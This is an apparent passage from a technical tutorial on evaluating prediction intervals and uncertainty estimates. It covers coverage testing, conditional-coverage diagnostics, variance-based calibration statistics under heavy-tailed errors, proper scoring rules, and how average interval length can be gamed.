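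In version C with 999 calibration points, of which 100 are outliers, about 41 of the 50 largest scores belong to outliers. Discarding those 41 lowers the half-width from $1.95\,\sigma(x)$ to $1.72\,\sigma(x)$ and clean coverage from 94.9% to 91.5%. Checking the 200 largest scores would find about 65 outliers. Discarding them would lower coverage to about 89.7%, slightly below the target, because the 35 remaining outliers would all have small scores. In Bashari and colleagues' experiments, the checks helped most when the target error rate was low and the reference set contained few outliers.

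The largest scores are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate coverage. To estimate it, the laboratory should check randomly chosen readings and keep the clean ones. Wang uses such a sample to certify the final intervals, however they were made. If $M$ of $n$ clean responses fall inside their intervals, an exact binomial calculation gives a lower limit for the true coverage. When all $n$ fall inside, the limit at 95% confidence is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 90.2% for $n=29$. Certifying 99% coverage at the same confidence takes at least 299 clean responses, and with exactly 299, all must fall inside.

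Good intervals often fail a test that requires all 29 clean responses to fall inside them. The uncorrected intervals in version C cover 94.9% of clean responses but have only a 22% chance of passing. With 300 clean responses, about 280 must fall inside to certify 90% coverage, and these intervals would pass roughly nine times in ten. If the true coverage is 91%, the laboratory needs about 5,400 clean responses for an 80% chance of certifying 90%.

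The test does not change the intervals, and a laboratory with a clean sample could calibrate on it instead. With 29 clean points, the threshold for a 90% interval is the 27th smallest score. Coverage then averages exactly 90% but varies by about 5 percentage points from one sample to another. With 300 clean points, it varies by 1.7 points, and the contaminated data are hardly worth repairing. But a 99.9% interval needs 999 clean points, so a laboratory that wants one and can check only a few hundred points would do better to check those with the largest scores in a large contaminated set.

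## Checking whether the intervals hold up

Whichever method produced the intervals, we need to test them on responses that played no part in fitting or calibration.

### Coverage and its sampling error

The basic check is marginal coverage on the test set. The number of responses inside their intervals follows a binomial distribution, even when the noise has heavy tails. With 10,000 test points and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/10{,}000}=0.003$, or 0.3 percentage points.

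This standard error applies only to the intervals being tested. True coverage also varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points for sets of 1,000. If a test on 10,000 points gives 88.5%, that is five standard errors below 90%, so these intervals almost certainly cover too little. But about 6% of calibration sets of 1,000 give a true coverage below 88.5%, so the result is weak evidence against the method. To test the method, we have to repeat the calibration on fresh data and average the coverage.

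At high coverage levels, it is better to report the number of misses. Intervals with 99.9% coverage should miss about 10 of 10,000 responses. If they miss exactly 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate still runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

If the test set contains outliers, one coverage figure is not enough. In version C of the running example, intervals that cover 90% of all responses cover 94.9% of the clean ones and 46% of the corrupted ones. With 10,000 test points, the standard errors of these two figures are 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points, so both are easy to estimate in a simulation. With real data, coverage can be split this way only for points that someone has checked by hand.

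### Coverage at different inputs

In a simulation with known noise, we can compute the coverage at each input exactly and summarise it by its squared distance from 90%, averaged over inputs. Chen and Li split this number into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared gap}=\text{variance of coverage across inputs}+(\text{average coverage}-0.9)^2.$$

For the constant-width intervals in version A, the first part is 0.012, which corresponds to a typical gap of 11 points. With 1,000 calibration points, the second part averages 0.00009. Normalising the scores by the true noise level removes the first part, so 0.00009 is the lowest average such a method can achieve with a calibration set of this size. Chen and Li recommend computing the gap within each run before averaging over runs, because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel.

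An interval can pass a coverage check at every input and still differ from the ideal interval. With normal noise, for example, an interval from $1.28\,\sigma(x)$ below the line up to infinity covers 90% of responses at every input, but the ideal 90% interval is $\pm1.645\,\sigma(x)$ around the line. *Conformal and kNN Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Algorithms in Metric Spaces* (Lugosi and Matabuena, 2025) measures the difference between a region and the ideal one by the probability that a response lands in exactly one of them, which is 10% in this example.

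On real data each input usually occurs once, so we have to pool test points to estimate coverage. The simplest way is to sort them into groups and average the absolute gap between each group's coverage and 90%. Chance inflates this average when the groups are small. In a group of 50 test points, coverage has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so even perfect intervals would show an average gap of about 3.4 percentage points.

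Another common measure is worst-slab coverage, the lowest coverage over all slabs that contain at least a chosen share of the test points, often a tenth. A slab is the set of inputs between two parallel planes, for example all patients whose age plus twice their weight lies in some range. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) criticizes this measure for ignoring over-coverage, since intervals that are far too wide everywhere would score very well.

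The search for the worst slab also finds bad luck. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, demonstrated this with eight inputs, of which only the first affected the noise level. They compared constant-width intervals with intervals that were correct at every input, using 1,500 test points:

| Measure | Constant width | Correct at every input |
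|---|---|---|
| True average gap from 90% | 0.098 | 0 |
| Average gap over groups | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage in the worst group | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Coverage in the worst slab | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Correlation between coverage and interval size | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| Classifier-based estimate of the average gap | 0.091 | −0.005 |

The worst slab had 79% measured coverage even when the true coverage was 90% in every slab. The measured coverage of one fixed slab holding the minimum 150 test points has a standard error of only 2.4 percentage points, but the search tries many slabs and keeps the one with the lowest coverage. Choosing the slab on one half of the test data and measuring its coverage on the other half, as Chen and Li did, removes this bias. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* deliberately omits this split because doing so reveals possible failures more readily, but the table shows that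 omitting it also produces apparent failures where none exist.

The group-based measures had the opposite problem. Braun and colleagues formed the groups by clustering on all eight inputs, so each group mixed quiet and noisy points, and the gap was almost the same for both kinds of interval. With five groups of 300, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.014. Measures that relate coverage to interval size cannot detect anything when all the intervals have the same size. Grouping test points by the value of the response is worse, because it puts together the most extreme responses, most of which even perfect intervals miss.

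### Predicting which responses fall outside

The last row of the table comes from a method that Braun and colleagues call the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. If coverage is 90% everywhere, nobody can predict from the inputs which responses will be missed. The procedure for a 90% target is:

1. Record for each test point whether the response lies inside its interval.
2. Divide the test set into five parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict coverage from the inputs.
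3. Where the predicted coverage is above 90%, count +0.1 for each response inside its interval and −0.9 for each one outside.
4. Where it is below 90%, count +0.9 for each response outside and −0.1 for each one inside.
5. Average these numbers over the test set.

If the classifier correctly identifies where coverage is above or below 90%, the result estimates the average absolute gap. That gap is 9.7 points for constant-width intervals in version A, where the classifier only has to learn that coverage drops below 90% at about $x=2.95$. If it places the boundary at $x=2$, the result is 7.9 points. Any classifier mistake lowers the expected result, so the method can overestimate the gap only through sampling error.

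A result near zero may therefore mean that the intervals are good or that the classifier is poor. On eight large regression datasets, dividing the inputs into groups recovered, on average, 34% of the largest gap any classifier found. LightGBM, a fast tree-ensemble method, recovered 69%, and Braun and colleagues recommend it as the default. The pretrained model TabICL recovered 73% but needs a graphics chip to run quickly. Restricting the same calculation to points on one side of 90% separates over-coverage from under-coverage.

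### Statistics based on the variance

Many models output a standard deviation and not an interval, and researchers often test it by comparing predicted variances with squared errors. Pernot, in the study of heavy-tailed errors, examines two such statistics. Let $u$ be the predicted standard deviation and $E$ the error. The relative calibration error is

$$\text{RCE}=\frac{\sqrt{\overline{u^2}}-\sqrt{\overline{E^2}}}{\sqrt{\overline{u^2}}},$$

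where the bar is an average over test points. It should be 0. The mean squared z-score (ZMS) is the average of $(E/u)^2$ and should be 1.

RCE doesn't depend on which error goes with which predicted standard deviation. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 for half the points and 3 for the other half, and a model predicts 3 for the first half and 1 for the second. RCE is exactly 0, while ZMS is $\tfrac12(9+\tfrac19)=4.56$. RCE is also more sensitive to a single extreme prediction. Replacing one of 1,000 correct standard deviations of 1 with 100 raises RCE from 0 to 0.70 but changes ZMS by about 0.001.

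The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which Levi and colleagues proposed, is the average absolute RCE over bins of test points sorted by $u$. Even perfectly calibrated predictions give an ENCE above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of points per bin. With normal errors, it averages about 0.056 with 100 points per bin and about 0.025 with 500. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses a different definition, which compares the mean squares without taking square roots. If every predicted standard deviation is 10% too small, the original formula gives 0.11 and this one gives 0.23, so a paper that reports an ENCE needs to state the formula and the number of bins.

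### Why the tests fail under heavy tails

To decide whether a ZMS of 0.9 differs significantly from 1, researchers use the bootstrap. They sample the test points with replacement to get a new dataset of the same size, recompute the ZMS, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results, usually corrected for bias and skewness, gives a confidence interval. The model passes if the interval contains 1.

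Pernot checked this procedure on simulated data in which every error was drawn with exactly the predicted standard deviation. Each setting had 1,000 datasets of 5,000 points, and a sound test would reject about 5% of the datasets. The predicted variances came from an inverse-gamma distribution, whose shape parameter $\nu_u$ determines how heavy its tail is.

- With normal z-scores and increasingly heavy-tailed variances, the ZMS test kept rejecting about 5%. The RCE test rejected over 20% at $\nu_u=2$, where the average predicted variance is infinite.
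- With Student-t z-scores, both tests became unreliable below 6 degrees of freedom. At 2.1, they rejected 35% of the datasets.

The bootstrap fails because it can only reuse errors that are already in the data. For Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, a tenth of the variance comes from errors beyond 12.9 standard deviations. We expect an error that large only once in 5,000 points, so many datasets contain none. Those datasets give a ZMS that is too low and a confidence interval that is too narrow.

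Pernot reports a surprisingly low rejection rate for 2.1 degrees of freedom. At that value, about 70% of the variance comes from errors too large to expect even once in 5,000 points, so a typical dataset has a ZMS near 0.3 and the test should reject nearly every dataset. A rejection rate of about a third would be more plausible near 3 degrees of freedom.

Pernot recommends measuring the skewness of the squared quantities before using either test. The skewness measure $\beta_{GM}$ is the mean minus the median, divided by the average distance from the median. It lies between −1 and 1, and is 0.64 for squares of normal errors. RCE is unreliable when $\beta_{GM}$ exceeds 0.6 for the squared predicted standard deviations or 0.8 for the squared errors. ZMS is unreliable when $\beta_{GM}$ exceeds 0.8 for the squared z-scores. These limits come from the distribution shapes in Pernot's examples and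 are only a rough guide.

The two tests disagreed on five of Pernot's nine real datasets and on 19 of 33 further sets of predictions for material properties. Two of the 33 passed the ZMS test despite huge ZMS values, because the confidence intervals around those values were very wide.

Binning the data does not help much, because each bin still contains the large errors. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses ENCE with 15 bins and notes that outliers distort it.

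The follow-up paper *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) replaces these tests with the coverage of the interval $\pm1.96u$. For Student-t errors with more than 3 degrees of freedom and the correct variance, this coverage stays within half a percentage point of 95%. Of the 33 materials datasets, 18 passed, 5 failed and 10 had tails too heavy to test. In the 5 that failed, the intervals covered slightly too much, at most 97%. The test works because the normal and Student-t distributions have nearly the same coverage at this width, so passing it doesn't show that coverage is right at other levels, such as 99%.

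### Scoring rules

A calibration test does not reward narrow intervals. Scoring rules combine calibration and width in one number, and we'll take lower values as better throughout. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. The three most common rules are:

- the interval score, which for an interval from $l$ to $u$ is its width plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the response misses it;
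- the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for a forecast with distribution function $F$ is $\int (F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\})^2\,dz$;
- the log score, which is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(y)$.

At $\alpha=0.1$, missing a response by one unit costs as much as 20 units of extra width. The CRPS has a closed form for a normal forecast. With $z$ the z-score, it is

$$u\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right],$$

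where $u$ is the predicted standard deviation and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and distribution function. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, print it with the opposite sign, which would make larger values better.

Under heavy tails, the average score may be infinite or have no usable standard error. For large errors, the interval score and CRPS grow in proportion to the error, so the errors need a finite mean for the average score and a finite variance for its standard error. The log score of a normal forecast grows with the square of the error, so the errors need a finite variance for the average and a finite fourth moment for the standard error. *MVG-CRPS* (2024) incorrectly describes this quadratic growth as exponential. The log score of a Student-t forecast grows only with the logarithm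 of the error.

The table gives these conditions for Student-t errors with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. The last two columns are for 1,000 standard normal errors and a forecaster who knows the mean and variance, before and after one error is replaced by a value of 100 standard deviations.

| Measure | Finite average | Finite standard error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | always | always | 90.0% | 89.9% |
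| 90% interval score | $\nu>1$ | $\nu>2$ | 4.13 | 6.09 |
| CRPS | $\nu>1$ | $\nu>2$ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Log score, normal forecast | $\nu>2$ | $\nu>4$ | 1.42 | 6.42 |
| Log score, Student-t forecast with $\nu=3$ | always | always | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| ZMS | $\nu>2$ | $\nu>4$ | 1.00 | 11.0 |

Without the outlier, the log score correctly ranks the normal forecast higher. A single bad reading among 1,000 reverses the ranking. If the aim is to predict clean responses, the outlier should not count, so here too it is best to score clean and corrupted test points separately.

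Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. For example, suppose a forecaster for version B may issue only normal distributions centred on the line. The log score is best when the standard deviation is $\sigma(x)$, which gives 90% intervals that cover 93.5% of responses. The CRPS is best at about $0.72\,\sigma(x)$, where coverage is 87%, and the 90% interval score is best at $0.83\,\sigma(x)$, where coverage is 90%. As *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains, the CRPS combines performance at all quantile levels, while the interval score uses only the two levels at the ends of the interval. A user who needs 90% intervals should therefore compare methods by the 90% interval score.

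### When measures disagree

Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. After they recalibrated models on the real data, at least one measure improved and another got worse for nearly every combination of dataset and recalibration method. An author could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing which measure to report. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) as the most dependable.

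Wibbeke and colleagues base this choice mostly on simulated predictions with normal errors, which they deliberately made worse. ENCE usually detected the change and the scoring rules usually did not, but the experiment counted a change in a metric only if it was at least 3%. When every standard deviation is 10% too small, ENCE is about 0.11, but the expected CRPS rises by 0.3% and the 90% interval score by 1.5%. In another test they multiplied every prediction by 0.9, and several scores improved. They count this as a mistake by the scoring rules, but the predictions may have become better. Each original prediction was the true response $y$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying it by 0.9 changes the mean squared error from $\sigma^2$ to $0.81\sigma^2+0.01y^2$, which is smaller whenever $|y|<4.4\sigma$. Because all the errors were normal, the experiment also could not show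 the weakness of ENCE under heavy tails.

The CWC has other problems. It is the average width divided by the range of the responses, multiplied by

$$1+e^{-50\,(\text{coverage}-0.9)}$$

if coverage is below 90%, and by 1 otherwise. Coverage of 89.9% instead of 90% doubles the criterion. A method with exactly 90% coverage would fall on the wrong side in about half of all tests. Dividing by the range also means that one extreme response can make every method look excellent.

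### Shorter intervals at equal coverage

Papers on conformal prediction usually compare methods by average interval length at equal coverage. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method can do better on this measure without giving better intervals. In its example, 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. One doctor tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Another tells three quarters of patients, chosen at random, "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0". Both doctors' intervals are correct for 60% of patients, but the second doctor's average 3.75 years instead of 4.

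The general version of the trick gives an empty or single-point interval with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a wider interval with coverage $(1-\alpha)/p$. The choice between them doesn't depend on the input, so a method with correct coverage at every input still has correct coverage at every input after the trick is applied, and the checks on conditional coverage don't detect it.

The trick shortens the average interval when length rises slowly enough with coverage. For a small adjustment, the length divided by the coverage must exceed the slope of the length curve at that coverage. In version A, the length at 90% coverage is $3.29\,\sigma(x)$, so the ratio is $3.7\,\sigma(x)$. The slope is $9.7\,\sigma(x)$, so the trick makes the intervals longer on average. The same is true in version B. Min and colleagues prove that the trick never shortens the average interval when the conformal scores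 are normally distributed.

Adding a constant to the responses can shorten the intervals when the model is badly biased. Min and colleagues did this on ten real datasets, so that most errors had nearly the same size, and reported shorter intervals on nine of them. On the bike-sharing data, the average length fell from 20.46 to 19.59 at 90% coverage. Someone who sees such an improvement should first look for bias in the predictions.

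Min and colleagues propose a diagnostic called interval stability, the variance of an interval's length across reruns of the method on the same input and calibration data. On the bike-sharing data, it was 0.58 for the trick and 0.03 for a normalised conformal method with a retrained noise model. On a dataset of blog comments, the normalised method had the higher value, 1.41 against 1.23 for the trick. A method with no randomness scores zero however bad its intervals are, so the diagnostic can detect randomness but not bad intervals.

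The interval score also reveals the trick. Suppose the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 around either +10 or −10, each half the time. Constant-width 90% intervals are 22.6 long and have an interval score of 23.5. Using the trick with $p=0.96$ reduces the average length to 22.1 but raises the score to 30.7, because the single-point intervals miss by about 10 units. The score of a constant-width interval is lowest at 90% coverage, so no random mixture of widths can score lower.

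Deliberate tricks to shorten intervals are probably rare, but intervals often get shorter in ways a user would dislike, such as by missing more responses at the noisiest inputs or more of the expensive insurance claims.

### What to report

Someone who publishes or delivers prediction intervals should report:

- the number of test and calibration points, and whether the calibration was repeated on fresh data;
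- coverage with its standard error, or the number of misses for levels of 99% and above;
- coverage for clean and corrupted test points separately, where known, and which of the two the intervals are meant to cover;
- coverage in groups chosen before looking at the results, with the size of each group, or a classifier-based estimate of the average gap;
- the mean and median width, and the number of infinite or empty intervals;
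- the interval score at the level in use;
- for any test based on the variance, the exact formula, the number of bins and the skewness $\beta_{GM}$;
- whether rerunning the method on the same data changes the intervals.

A plot of errors against predicted standard deviations is also useful. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) recommends a similar plot, with predicted variances, for spotting outliers and judging reliability at different noise levels.
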